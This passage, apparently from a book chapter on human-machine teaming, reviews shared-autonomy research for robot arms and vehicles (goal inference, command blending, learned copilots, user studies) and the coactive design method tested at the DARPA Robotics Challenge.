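Under shared autonomy, a person and a machine move the same robot at the same time, unlike the pilot and photographer in a drone crew, who have separate jobs. In a typical case, a person with limited use of their hands wants a robot arm to pick up a cup. The arm may have seven joints, but a joystick tilts along only two axes, so steering is slow and awkward. The robot can place its gripper precisely, but it has to infer which object the user wants from their rough steering, and then help without getting in the way.

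In 1963, before either "shared control" or "shared autonomy" was in use as a term, Ray Goertz described mechanical arms for handling radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's movements were imprecise. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to work on a German space robot nearly twenty years later. The survey uses the two terms interchangeably. It covers 195 papers published by three leading robotics venues between 2020 and 2024, in which the most common application was helping people with disabilities.

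### Guessing the goal

*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) sets out a method that many later systems build on. The robot estimates how likely each goal is, works out what it would do to reach the most likely one, and combines that action with the user's command.

The easiest guess is the object nearest to the gripper. But this ignores where the user started, so a user who reaches past a bottle towards a box will seem to want the bottle for most of the way. A better rule looks at the whole path. It assumes that people steer towards their goals fairly efficiently, so the probability of a path falls exponentially as its cost rises:

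P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of the path for that goal)

Suppose paths are compared only by length. The user's path so far, plus the shortest way on to the bottle, is 60 cm, while a direct path from the start would have been 50 cm. For the box, the figures are 72 cm and 70 cm. The user has gone 10 cm out of the way if they want the bottle but only 2 cm if they want the box, so the box is more likely to be the goal, even if the bottle is closer.

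Dragan and Srinivasa tried both rules on recordings of eight people steering a robot arm towards the farther of two objects. The path rule picked the right object for much more of each movement. Using the farther object as the target was unfair to the nearest-object rule, but the path rule still did better after they allowed for this. However, if two objects stood in line, a slight wobble made the path rule favour the farther one. Another problem was that some users moved one joint at a time, which doesn't look like an efficient path to any object.

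### Blending two commands

Once the robot has a likely goal, it plans its own movement and blends the two commands:

u = (1 − α)u_human + α·u_robot

Here u is the command the arm carries out, such as a velocity, and α is the robot's share of control. At α = 0 the user has full control, and at α = 1 the robot does. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) explains that α can stay fixed or change during the task. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should rise with the robot's confidence, an estimate of how likely its guess is to be right. In their experiment, confidence was zero beyond a certain distance from the predicted object and rose to one as the user reached it. The probability of the predicted goal could also serve as the measure of confidence.

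Suppose cup A is ahead and to the right, behind a jug, and cup B is to the left. The robot starts by giving each cup a probability of 0.5. The user then pushes the joystick right, which someone who wants cup A is three times as likely to do as someone who wants cup B. By Bayes' rule, each push to the right triples the odds in favor of cup A, from 1:1 to 3:1 and then 9:1. Let α = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the likelier cup, so that the robot gives no help when the cups are equally likely. The user keeps commanding 10 cm/s to the right, while the robot's planned route past the jug begins at 10 cm/s forward.

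| Pushes to the right | Probability of cup A | Robot's share (α) | Movement of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 cm/s right, 5 cm/s forward |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 2 cm/s right, 8 cm/s forward |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.7 cm/s right, 9.3 cm/s forward |

If the user does want cup A, this is excellent help. They pushed straight at the jug, and the arm went round it.

### A goal missing from the list

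Suppose the user wants a bowl on the far right, which isn't on the robot's list. The user pushes right as before, so the table doesn't change. After two pushes, the robot gives cup A a probability of 0.9 and takes four fifths of the control. The user sees the arm going the wrong way and pushes right again, but the robot counts that push as further evidence for cup A.

Bayes' rule causes this because it compares the goals on the list only with each other. For example, a person might push right 30% of the time if they wanted cup A, 10% if they wanted cup B, and 90% if they wanted the bowl. If the designer lists only the two cups, with equal starting probabilities, two pushes to the right raise the probability of cup A to 90%. If the designer also lists the bowl, with the same starting probability as each cup, the same two pushes give the bowl a probability of 89% and cup A only 10%.

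In a trial with a real robot arm in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021), a user wanted to open a drawer, but the robot's list of possible goals contained only a notepad and a roll of tape. The drawer and the notepad were both in front of the arm, so at first the robot helped by moving forward. When the user turned towards the drawer, the robot kept pulling towards the notepad, and the arm got stuck between the two commands.

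Dragan and Srinivasa had proved that blending can't trap an arm permanently, except in contrived cases such as a robot that exactly cancels whatever the user does. But the proof shows only that some input will move the arm, not that the user will find that input or that it leads to the drawer.

The designers specified the list of goals, so a robot that can only choose from it is closer to automation than to autonomy, however smoothly it takes over. Nobody had specified the drawer situation, and the robot handled it as if it were a familiar one.

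Several groups have tried to fix this. The method in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) checks whether any known goal explains the user's behaviour well enough, instead of only picking the best match. For example, someone who wants cup A might push right once or twice, but wouldn't carry on past the cup. When no known goal fits, the robot lets the user lead, learns the new goal from their actions and adds it to its list. This helped considerably with unknown goals, and the robot still performed well on known ones. The robot in the drawer trial also learned from earlier attempts. The user led the arm towards the drawer, and the robot took over once it recognised the task.

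Both fixes require the user to do the job with little help at least once. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) addresses the problem that a person in a kitchen could want almost anything, from opening the oven to pouring coffee. Its robot keeps revising a short list of plausible goals as the scene changes, so the right one is more likely to be on the list when the user starts to move. The robot still can't infer a goal that isn't on the list at that moment.

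Users can also have trouble switching from one goal on the list to another. After ten pushes at 3:1, the odds for cup A are about 59,000 to 1, and it takes ten equally clear pushes the other way to make them even again. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) found a worse version of this problem with simulated users. In that system, users could choose between coffee cups with the joystick while the robot was unsure, but once it was confident, they could only adjust how the arm approached the chosen cup. A user who switched cups late could no longer steer the arm to the other one. Changing how the robot learned to interpret the joystick, so that users kept some way to redirect it, largely solved the problem.

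### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending has another drawback, which is that the robot does nothing useful until it has a favourite goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed that the robot should instead choose the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. In symbols, it picks the action a that minimises

Σ p(g) · C(a, g)

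where p(g) is the probability of goal g and C(a, g) is the cost of taking action a now and then going on to reach g. Imagine two cups ahead of the arm, one on each side, and let the cost be the seconds needed to finish.

| Next movement | Seconds if the user wants A | Seconds if the user wants B | Average if A is 50% likely | Average if A is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
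| Towards A | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Towards B | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.6 |

When there is a 50% chance that the user wants cup A, the robot goes straight ahead, because that is useful whichever cup the user wants. It turns towards cup A only once A is more than 75% likely. Under the blending rule with α = 2p − 1, it would have given no help at 50%.

The best action is too hard to compute, because the robot would have to consider everything the user might do next and what each input would reveal. Javdani and colleagues instead use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which evaluates each goal as if the robot were about to learn which one is right. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. It also still needs a complete list of goals. If the user wants the bowl but only two cups are on the list, the robot will calculate the best compromise between the cups.

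### Learning without a list

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes an assisting program, called a copilot, that works without a list of goals. The copilot learns by trial and error how good each action is likely to be, given the state of the vehicle and what the user is pressing. Part of its reward is for outcomes that are nearly always good, such as not crashing. The rest comes from the user, who indicates at the end whether the attempt succeeded. The copilot treats the user's input like an extra sensor reading and learns what it implies without identifying a goal.

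The copilot rejects actions that are much worse than the best one and takes the remaining action closest to the user's choice, rather than averaging the two commands. A tolerance setting determines how much worse is acceptable. If the best action scores 10, the worst scores 0 and the tolerance is 0.6, any action scoring at least 4 is acceptable. If the user then steers left with the engine off, which scores 2, the copilot might steer left with the engine on, which scores 7, even though steering right would score 10. The user still sees the vehicle respond to the steering, which people need to control anything in real time.

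The test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot had no information about the flags' location. The table shows the results with simulated players, each with a different fault. On its own, the copilot crashed in 16% of attempts but landed between the flags in only 3%.

| Simulated player | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
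|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change actions | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Sometimes presses the wrong key | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Steers sideways and ignores gravity | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

Twelve people then played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, on an easier version with a sturdier spacecraft. All twelve landed successfully more often and crashed less with the copilot. The teams also landed successfully more often than the copilot alone, but crashed more often. Teaming helped more clearly here than in most of the experiments on advice and decisions, probably because neither the player nor the copilot could do the job alone. The player could see the flags but couldn't fly well, and the copilot could fly but had no information about where to land.

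Four people also flew a real drone, which they had to land on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair. The copilot could find the pad but not the object. Its help again made a large difference, although Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal. The trial is also not quite a test of their method, because they set the tolerance so that the drone did exactly what the user pressed and flew itself whenever the user pressed nothing. People turned the camera first and then let go of the controls. Sheridan and Verplank would have called this trading control, where the person and the machine take turns, rather than sharing it.

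*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) objects that learning without a list of goals takes a great many attempts, and that asking the user to judge each one may be tiring or impossible. Reddy and colleagues reduced this burden by training the copilot in simulation first. They also found that when a list of goals was available and the model of the user was roughly right, inferring the goal worked better than having the copilot work everything out from raw inputs. A good list is therefore useful, but it is dangerous to treat an incomplete one as complete. The copilot is similarly limited by its training, and one that has only learned to land won't be much help to someone who wants to hover.

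### When users prefer slower help

Dragan and Srinivasa's eight participants steered the robot arm by moving their own bodies in front of a camera. In the timid mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but levelled off before it took over completely. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The experimenters made the robot's first guess right in half the tasks and wrong in the rest, and made some tasks hard by putting the object at the edge of the user's reach.

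Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and they took 30 seconds longer when the robot guessed wrong than when it guessed right. When it guessed right on a hard task, every participant was faster with aggressive help, but when it guessed wrong, timid help was faster. By the study's estimate, aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That break-even point implies that a wrong guess loses about five times as much time as a right guess saves (0.84 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 5). The exact figure comes from eight students and one way of being wrong, so it shouldn't be applied to other robots, but designers have good reason to expect that wrong guesses will lose more time than right ones save there too.

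Participants mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. But when the task was easy and the robot guessed correctly, some preferred timid help even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. The preference for speed may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Users in one study preferred a fully autonomous mode for a complicated movement in simulation, where autonomy saved a lot of time. In another, autonomy saved very little time, and users preferred to grasp objects manually. The journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concluded that the robot's share of control should depend on the particular user as well as on the robot's confidence.

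Some participants followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising they were no longer in control, and thought the arm was matching them very well. This is a very direct case of people underestimating a machine's freedom to act, although Dragan and Srinivasa don't say how many participants it happened to. It did no harm because the robot had guessed right, but when the robot guessed wrong, people noticed and quickly resisted.

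Later studies have also found that users care about more than speed. Javdani and colleagues report that users of the expected-cost method finished faster and with less input than users of ordinary blending, but gave it mixed ratings because some disliked giving up control for speed. Players in the Lunar Lander experiment found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much in trying to keep the craft steady. In a 2025 experiment by Collier, Narayan and Admoni, more help from an assistive robot improved success and efficiency but reduced people's sense of being in control.

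One problem is that users can't see what the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that people keep steering after the robot has correctly inferred their goal, which wastes effort, and don't notice a wrong inference until the arm is well off course. Its solution is for the robot to exaggerate its movement, for example by heading clearly towards the tissue box, so that the user can tell what it has inferred. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) used pictures and sounds to show 25 people which object the robot had picked out. The robot's inference was identical in every condition, so any difference between conditions would come from the display.

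Most of this evidence comes from small, short studies. Hagenow and colleagues found that 41 of the 195 papers they reviewed had fewer than two participants, which usually means nobody ran a proper user study. Among the rest, the median was ten people, and most experiments lasted less than an hour. Someone who lives with a robot arm for years may learn how it behaves and stop minding the loss of control, but they may also change their own habits to suit it. Hagenow and colleagues imagine a robot that is very good at making coffee and terrible at making tea, whose owner gradually drinks more coffee. An hour-long laboratory study can't detect that change, and it would appear as an improvement on a measure of success.

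### Brain and eye control at three levels

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports one of the few trials that compare several levels of automation on the same task. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, and each pair had ten minutes to get the right food and drink to both people. The trial used the three settings described earlier. Users steered the robot with their eyes at the lowest setting, sent it to landmarks at the middle one, and only chose a meal and a drink at the highest, using brain signals.

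| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded (of 15) | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Pairs that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Participants generally preferred the highest setting and rated it the easiest to use and the least work. The difference between 12 and 10 successes was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the middle setting was more reliable. Participants may have felt more in control in the middle setting than in the highest (p = 0.065).

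A pair could fail only by running out of time or by receiving the wrong item. No pair ran out of time at the highest setting, so all five failures there must have been wrong items, compared with two in the middle setting. In offline tests, the software that read the brain signals chose correctly between two options only 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. Each pair had four such choices to make, and at 59% accuracy all four would be right only about one time in eight. The pairs did much better than that, probably because the system waited for three matching readings in a row and because users could cancel a wrong choice by clenching their jaw.

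The settings differed in more than the amount of automation, so the results can't be attributed to that alone. Users selected objects with their eyes at the two lower settings but with brain signals at the highest, and eye tracking was much more dependable. When the robot dropped something, the user had to repeat the command at the lowest setting, whereas the robot retried once by itself at the middle setting and kept trying at the highest. The paper acknowledges that eye tracking might have changed the result for the highest setting. With eye tracking, a robot with the same freedom could have delivered fewer wrong meals because it would have detected users' choices more reliably.

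The participants were also healthy volunteers, not the people such systems are meant for. Healthy people find it tedious to steer a robot by eye to get pasta. Someone who depends on carers for every meal may care much more about steering it themselves, or may find the effort even more tiring.

### Control that changes from moment to moment

In the kitchen, the experimenters chose a setting and kept it for the whole task, whereas in blended control the robot's share can change many times before the arm reaches the cup. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers on robots whose level of autonomy changes while they work. Researchers have mostly asked who should start a change, why and when. These questions suit a rescue robot that switches to working alone when it loses its radio link. They are harder to apply to the two cups,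 where the robot's share rises from nothing to four fifths in two pushes of a joystick and nobody hands over control at any particular moment.

Newer systems vary the robot's share of control even more freely. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), people used a game controller to empty a container with a robot arm. The robot helps from the start rather than waiting until the arm is near an object. It adjusts its share continuously and reduces it if the user seems to have changed their mind. *Assistron* (2026) combines a joystick and spoken requests with a vision-language-action model, a type of AI model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Users had to rearrange objects to match a layout that the robot hadn't seen. They steered for 41.7% of the time and spoke for 14.8%, and the robot worked without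 input for the remaining 43.5%. These averages describe the whole task reasonably well, but at any given moment the user might have been doing nearly everything or nothing.

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale has no good place for this kind of blended control. When α is 0.8, the user hasn't chosen from a list, approved a plan or had a set time in which to veto one, yet their hand still contributes a fifth of the movement. A defender of levels could fairly answer that α is itself a scale from full human control to full machine control, and a more exact one than the ten levels. It works very well as a description of who is moving the arm.

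The value of α doesn't show whether the robot should have that much control. It was 0.8 both for the user who wanted cup A and for the user who wanted the bowl, but the robot steered the first around a jug and overrode most of what the second was asking for. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment varied how readily the robot took over and whether it had guessed the user's goal correctly, and the better mode depended on whether the guess was right. Raising the robot's share of control is therefore a poor substitute for improving its guess, and a designer who wants to raise it would benefit from first finding out how often the robot is wrong about what people want.

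## Designing for interdependence instead of levels

Designers who give up levels of automation still have to decide what a machine will do and how people will follow and correct it. The most developed alternative starts from the ways people and machines depend on each other while they work. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods, who together wrote the seven objections to levels, each helped write at least one of the two main papers behind this alternative.

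### Ten challenges for a team player

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) began with how people work together. They described a Basic Compact, in which people agree, often without saying so, to pursue shared goals and to warn each other before dropping out. Drivers have such a compact about the rules of the road, and a driver who breaks them to get someone to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the car has become unpredictable.

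Of the ten things they think a machine must do to take part in such an agreement, five matter most here. The machine has to be predictable, because people plan their actions around what they expect others to do. Greater autonomy can make a machine less predictable. If it keeps adapting to its operator's habits, the operator may no longer know what to expect and may stop adapting in return. The machine also has to be directable, so that people can change its behaviour when priorities change.

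An automated system should make its status and intentions obvious. The flight management systems on airliners often failed to do this, leaving pilots wondering what the automation was doing and would do next. The system should also help people direct their attention to the right things. When ice builds up on one wing, for example, an autopilot can compensate without any sign of trouble until it is close to its limit. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues say that such alarms mostly go off too early or too late.

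The last of the five is to limit the time and effort that coordination takes, including signalling and monitoring. At an army exercise, Klein and colleagues watched a brigade commander call a member of his staff to make sure the man had noticed a change on a shared display. The display showed the change, but the commander couldn't tell who had seen it, so he did an aide's job by calling to check.

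Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into the agreements people make, but they imagined that agents might one day be teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be. AI agents can now discuss a goal in ordinary language, so some of the ten challenges look much closer to being met than they did in 2004. But a designer could have improved the autopilot on the icy wing without giving it language, by thinking about what the crew would have to know.

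### Three requirements

A programmer can't do much with the advice to make a machine's intentions obvious. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, tried to turn such advice into specifications for screens and software. Their method has three requirements:

- Observability means that each party can see what matters about the other's state, and what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
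- Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning.
- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

An operator with too much information may be as badly off as one with too little, so the designer's aim is to provide just enough for the particular ways the operator and the system will help each other.

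Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. The robot could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one. When it was unsure, it sent a picture to a person's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question, and if no answer came in time, it decided for itself. The three requirements follow from letting a person help. The person has to see the obstacle, the robot has to ask before it goes on, and the answer has to change what the robot does.

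The robot could manage without that help, so this is an example of what Johnson and colleagues call soft interdependence. Hard interdependence arises when one party lacks something the job requires, as a cargo car needs an engine to pull it. Soft interdependence covers help that is useful but not required, such as mentioning that it has started to rain. In their experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft interdependence. An ordinary list of who does what would leave out most of this help because it is optional.

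Help also creates new work. A guide dog gives a blind person a way to navigate, but the person now has to control where the dog goes. Johnson and colleagues therefore tell designers to recheck the whole system after every change, which is their practical answer to the substitution myth.

### Working through a door

The main tool of coactive design is the interdependence analysis table. The designer splits a task into steps, lists what each step requires, and rates how well each party could perform the step and how much the other could help. Johnson and colleagues use colours for the ratings, but the example below uses words. In it, an imaginary robot has to open a door while its operator watches from another building over a link with a half-second delay. Most of the ratings follow those that Johnson and colleagues gave for picking up a hose.

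| Step | Robot performs | Operator's help | Operator performs | Robot's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the door without falling | Reliable | Not possible | Unable | Not possible |
| Find the handle | Unable | Essential | Reliable | Saves time |
| Put the hand on the handle | Mostly reliable | Adds reliability | Mostly reliable | Adds reliability |
| Check the grip | Unable | Essential | Reliable | Not possible |
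| Turn the handle and push | Mostly reliable | Adds reliability | Partly able | Essential |

In the first row, nobody can keep a robot upright by remote control with a half-second delay, so the designer needs very good walking software and doesn't need to give the operator balance controls.

On the second row, the operator can spot the handle but also needs a way to pass its position to the robot. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes one solution. The operator drags a virtual door until it lines up with the door in the camera picture, then right-clicks it to send the robot through. Because errors in the robot's motion sensors accumulate, the virtual door slowly drifts from the real one. The operator can see from the gap how wrong the robot's estimate has become, and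 can drag the virtual door back.

Neither the operator nor the robot is fully reliable at placing the robot's hand, so the designer should let either of them try. The operator should also see where the arm would end up before it moves. To check the grip, the operator needs a view from the side, because the hand hides the handle from the robot's head camera. The robot has to wait for this check before it turns the handle.

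Suppose the designer had instead put the task at level 5 of the ten-level scale, where the computer acts once the person agrees. That level calls for a display of the robot's proposal and a button to approve it. The designer couldn't work out from the level that the operator needs a side view, or when the robot should pause. The operator could also only approve or refuse the proposal, when the most useful thing they could do is move the hand three centimetres to the left. Giving each step its own level would help with the walking, but not with the rest.

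Johnson and colleagues admit that a creative designer could have invented their features without the method. They claim only that the method makes the process repeatable and provides criteria for judging the result. That seems fair, although the table is only as reliable as its ratings, which designers have to estimate and then revise as the system changes.

The table also has no row for a situation that nobody foresaw, such as a door that someone has chained shut, just as the robot arm's list of goals lacked the drawer. Johnson and colleagues deal with surprises by keeping several ways of doing each step, so that the operator has something else to try. This is sensible, but because it relies on the operator, the method offers less guidance for a machine that has to handle surprises on its own.

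### The virtual contest

The main field test of coactive design was the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition that the Pentagon's research agency ran to encourage the development of robots that could help after disasters. Johnson and Bradshaw worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), whose team used coactive design throughout the competition.

The first stage, in 2013, took place in simulation. Each team controlled the same virtual humanoid robot, Atlas, with a delay of at least half a second. The teams had five attempts at each of three tasks: crossing rough ground, driving a car, and connecting a hose and turning on a valve. DARPA limited how much data the teams could send, to encourage autonomous robots. The IHMC team accepted a penalty for using more data so that the operator could stay involved.

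The team's attempt to automate the hose task best illustrates what the method adds. The team first recorded the movements of a successful grasp and played them back as a script. This failed repeatedly, because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. The team then played the script one step at a time and showed the operator each movement in advance, but an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abort and write a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

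On the ten-level scale, the team had moved from roughly level 7 down to level 5 without solving the problem. They solved it by letting the operator respond with more than yes or no, and the scale has no level for that. This is an engineer's account and not an experiment, because nobody counted the failures of the earlier versions, but it at least compares versions built by one team for one task.

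According to the team's records, it used 50 scripts in its five hose attempts at the contest, and half of them ran without intervention. The operator paused scripts about nine times per attempt and made about seven corrections. Eight scripts failed anyway, but the team recovered from every failure.

The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm couldn't reach the position. The other 1% went through basic controls for individual joints. Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five attempts would have failed without the joint controls, so how often people use a feature can be a poor guide to how much they need it. A designer going by the usage figures might well have removed those controls.

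IHMC won with 52 of 60 points, and the team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39. Each team's robot fell 12 times. This fits Johnson and colleagues' explanation that IHMC did well by recovering from problems rather than by avoiding them, although the score doesn't show how each team lost its points.

### The trials and the finals

At the trials in December 2013, the teams used real robots for eight tasks of 30 minutes each. The operator was out of sight of the robot, and the communication link alternated between good and bad. IHMC came second of 17 teams, according to Johnson (2015). The team skipped the driving task and scored nothing on the ladder, which it had never practised, but did better than it expected with the hose. During the valve task, the robot fell because its operators forgot to make it stand up before walking and a weak knee gave way.

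In the 2015 finals, teams had an hour to complete a course of eight tasks. IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day and completed seven tasks. On the second day it completed all eight in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, which won the team second place and $1 million. *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects* (Inside Autonomous Vehicles) reports that only three teams finished the course within the hour.

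Four people ran the robot in the finals, but only one controlled it. A co-pilot read from a checklist based on mistakes made in practice and stepped in when the operator was about to make another, while two others planned the run. IHMC reports that the co-pilot prevented many failures. A table with columns for one robot and one operator would not show this teamwork. It was also labor-intensive, with four people coordinating to get one robot through a door.

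The finals also required more autonomy than the earlier stages. In the virtual contest the team had kept the robot's autonomy to a minimum, but the finals allowed only an hour for everything, so it added computer vision to help the operator find objects. Afterwards it built longer automatic behaviours, such as picking up balls from the floor, which the operator could pause to correct a misplaced footstep and then resume. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition says its ultimate goal is a robot that completes the whole course by itself. Supporters of coactive design want designers to add autonomy without taking away people's ability to see and correct what the machine is doing.

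### What a competition can show

The team members credit the method for part of their success. Johnson and colleagues say it made their system flexible and saved development time, because they could see early that software for recognising the hose would never be as reliable as a person looking at a picture. John Carff, the main operator, told Studeri in *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition* that some rivals could only tell their robots to move somewhere, while he could preview the arm's path and check that it wouldn't hit anything.

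But Johnson's lessons from the trials also include reliable hardware, solid software practices and good methods of walking on two legs. According to the institute's final report, a major reason for success was that one program could crash without bringing down the robot. The operators also practised several times a day in the last weeks before the finals.

A competition can't separate these causes. Nobody knows how the same team would have done without coactive design, and the teams differed in skill, money and, after the first stage, robots. The method's inventors were also the ones who judged that it had helped. The virtual contest is better evidence than the later stages because every team had the same simulated robot, but a team could still have won it through better walking software or a calmer operator.

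A rival's results in the finals are another reason for caution. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that the joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, which also used an Atlas, completed seven tasks each day without a fall or a reset. Its total of 14 was only one fewer than IHMC's.

DARPA arranged for outside observers, led by the firm Boston Engineering, which describes the finals as the setting for the industry's most extensive study of how autonomy and interaction affect human-robot teams (Boston Engineering, 2022). But the observers could only compare teams that had chosen their own methods. A better test would give several groups of developers the same robot and deadline, have some use the interdependence table and others a scale of levels, and then have outsiders operate the resulting systems. This would be expensive, which is probably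 why nobody in this literature reports having done it. The case for coactive design therefore rests mostly on how well it explains particular successes and failures. It explains the hose example better than levels do, but this is much weaker evidence than one would want before making the method a standard.

### Finding failures earlier

The interdependence table shows where one party could help the other, but not how the help might go wrong. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a method that is meant to find such failures while a system is still being designed. It treats the person and the machine as each repeating a loop of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. The designer draws both loops and marks each point where one party observes what the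 other does.

At each of these points, the designer works through a list of possible faults. The designer checks whether the machine's output is accurate enough, whether it changes a lot when the input changes a little, and whether it gets worse gradually or suddenly at the edge of the conditions the machine was built for. The designer also considers whether people will use the output as intended, and then traces the causes and effects of each fault.

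Larwood and colleagues apply this to an imaginary AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. One fault is that the recommended sequence keeps changing. The system could instead keep its current recommendation unless a new one is clearly better, for instance by at least two minutes. Another fault is that the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the system or follow its advice without understanding it. The same display fault can therefore lead one person to underuse a machine and another to rely on it too much, so a designer who only measures how often people accept its advice could easily miss the cause.

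The method has not been tested in the field. Its example is invented, but was inspired by a 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner during a fuel emergency. Its main advantage over the interdependence table is that it accounts for timing, which matters because even accurate help is useless if it arrives after the controller has decided.

Designers can also start from requirements that other people have already written. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 of them from 14 sources, including standards from NASA and the FAA, and sorted them into six categories:

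- sharing information
- control and coordination
- communication and support for decisions
- safety
- monitoring the team's performance
- the team's basic capabilities and authority

These divide into 21 subcategories. When the researchers tried the scheme on 448 requirements from other sources, they could classify 412, or 92%.

Mavridou and colleagues considered using levels of autonomy as their framework but decided against it, because levels describe ways of collaborating rather than concrete requirements. Their decision gives the critics of levels some support from people who were trying to help engineers write specifications, not to win the argument about levels. Their scheme still includes levels as one adjustable feature among many. One of their examples of control and coordination is a person setting a robot's level of automation.

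An engineer can use a taxonomy like this as a checklist and notice, for example, that 40 requirements cover safety and none cover monitoring performance. But five experts and a high rate of classification show only that the categories are clear and cover most of the requirements people write, not that a robot that meets those requirements is easier to work with.

### Tool or teammate

All this work describes machines as members of a team, which some researchers think is a mistake. The best-known critic is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he agrees that a single scale of automation is misleading, because it implies that people must lose control as machines do more. He proposes measuring automation and human control separately, and argues that a system can often have a lot of both.

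Shneiderman wants most machines to be like a phone camera, which is highly automated but also gives the user a great deal of control. The camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer chooses the picture and the moment. A piano gives the player a great deal of control with little automation, while an airbag is highly automated and gives the occupant little control.

Shneiderman's view is close to that of Bradshaw and colleagues, even though his second dimension looks like the opposite of self-directedness and his camera might seem to be a case of what they call under-reliance. The Mars rovers' engineers had to direct much of what the rovers did, whereas a photographer can change the focus but usually doesn't bother. Shneiderman is asking for control that people can use when they want it, which is very nearly what Johnson and colleagues mean by directability.

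The disagreement over the word "teammate" is sharper. Shneiderman thinks the word encourages designers to build machines that imitate people, when machines are most useful for what people can't do, such as searching huge databases or seeing in infrared. He also worries that the word blurs responsibility. He prefers terms such as "supertool" and "tele-bot", and the second describes IHMC's Atlas quite well.

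Interdependence doesn't require a human-like machine. The engine and the cargo car in Johnson and colleagues' example are interdependent, though neither is anything like a human colleague. A virtual arm that turns red probably helped Carff more than a robot that could chat would have. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) similarly presents "teaming intelligence" as an approach to choosing and building AI capabilities rather than an extra capability to add. A designer could fill in the whole table for the door while thinking of the robot as a tool.

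This reply works for coactive design but less well for the ten challenges, because Klein and colleagues wanted agents to understand and accept the team's goals, which is a lot to ask of a tool. Rebensky and colleagues' experiment with drone "teammates" suggests that the name may also matter less to users than either side assumes.

Johnson and colleagues still differ from Shneiderman on whether the machine should ever direct the person. In their view, directability runs both ways. IHMC's robot first fell in the finals because the team ordered a long step down without first choosing the posture it requires. Software could have refused the order until someone changed the posture. Shneiderman could accept that as a safety feature of a good tool, as long as the operator could override it. But an operator who overrode a correct refusal would make the robot fall, while a mistaken refusal with no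 override would leave it stuck on the blocks with the clock running. Designers have to choose which of these failures to risk, whether they call the robot a tool or a teammate.

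## Accident reports, incident reports and operating experience

The airlines that gave up fixed levels of automation had found that the levels didn't match how pilots fly, according to *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (Abbott, McKenney and Railsback, 2013), the FAA working group report that Jamieson and Skraaning quote.

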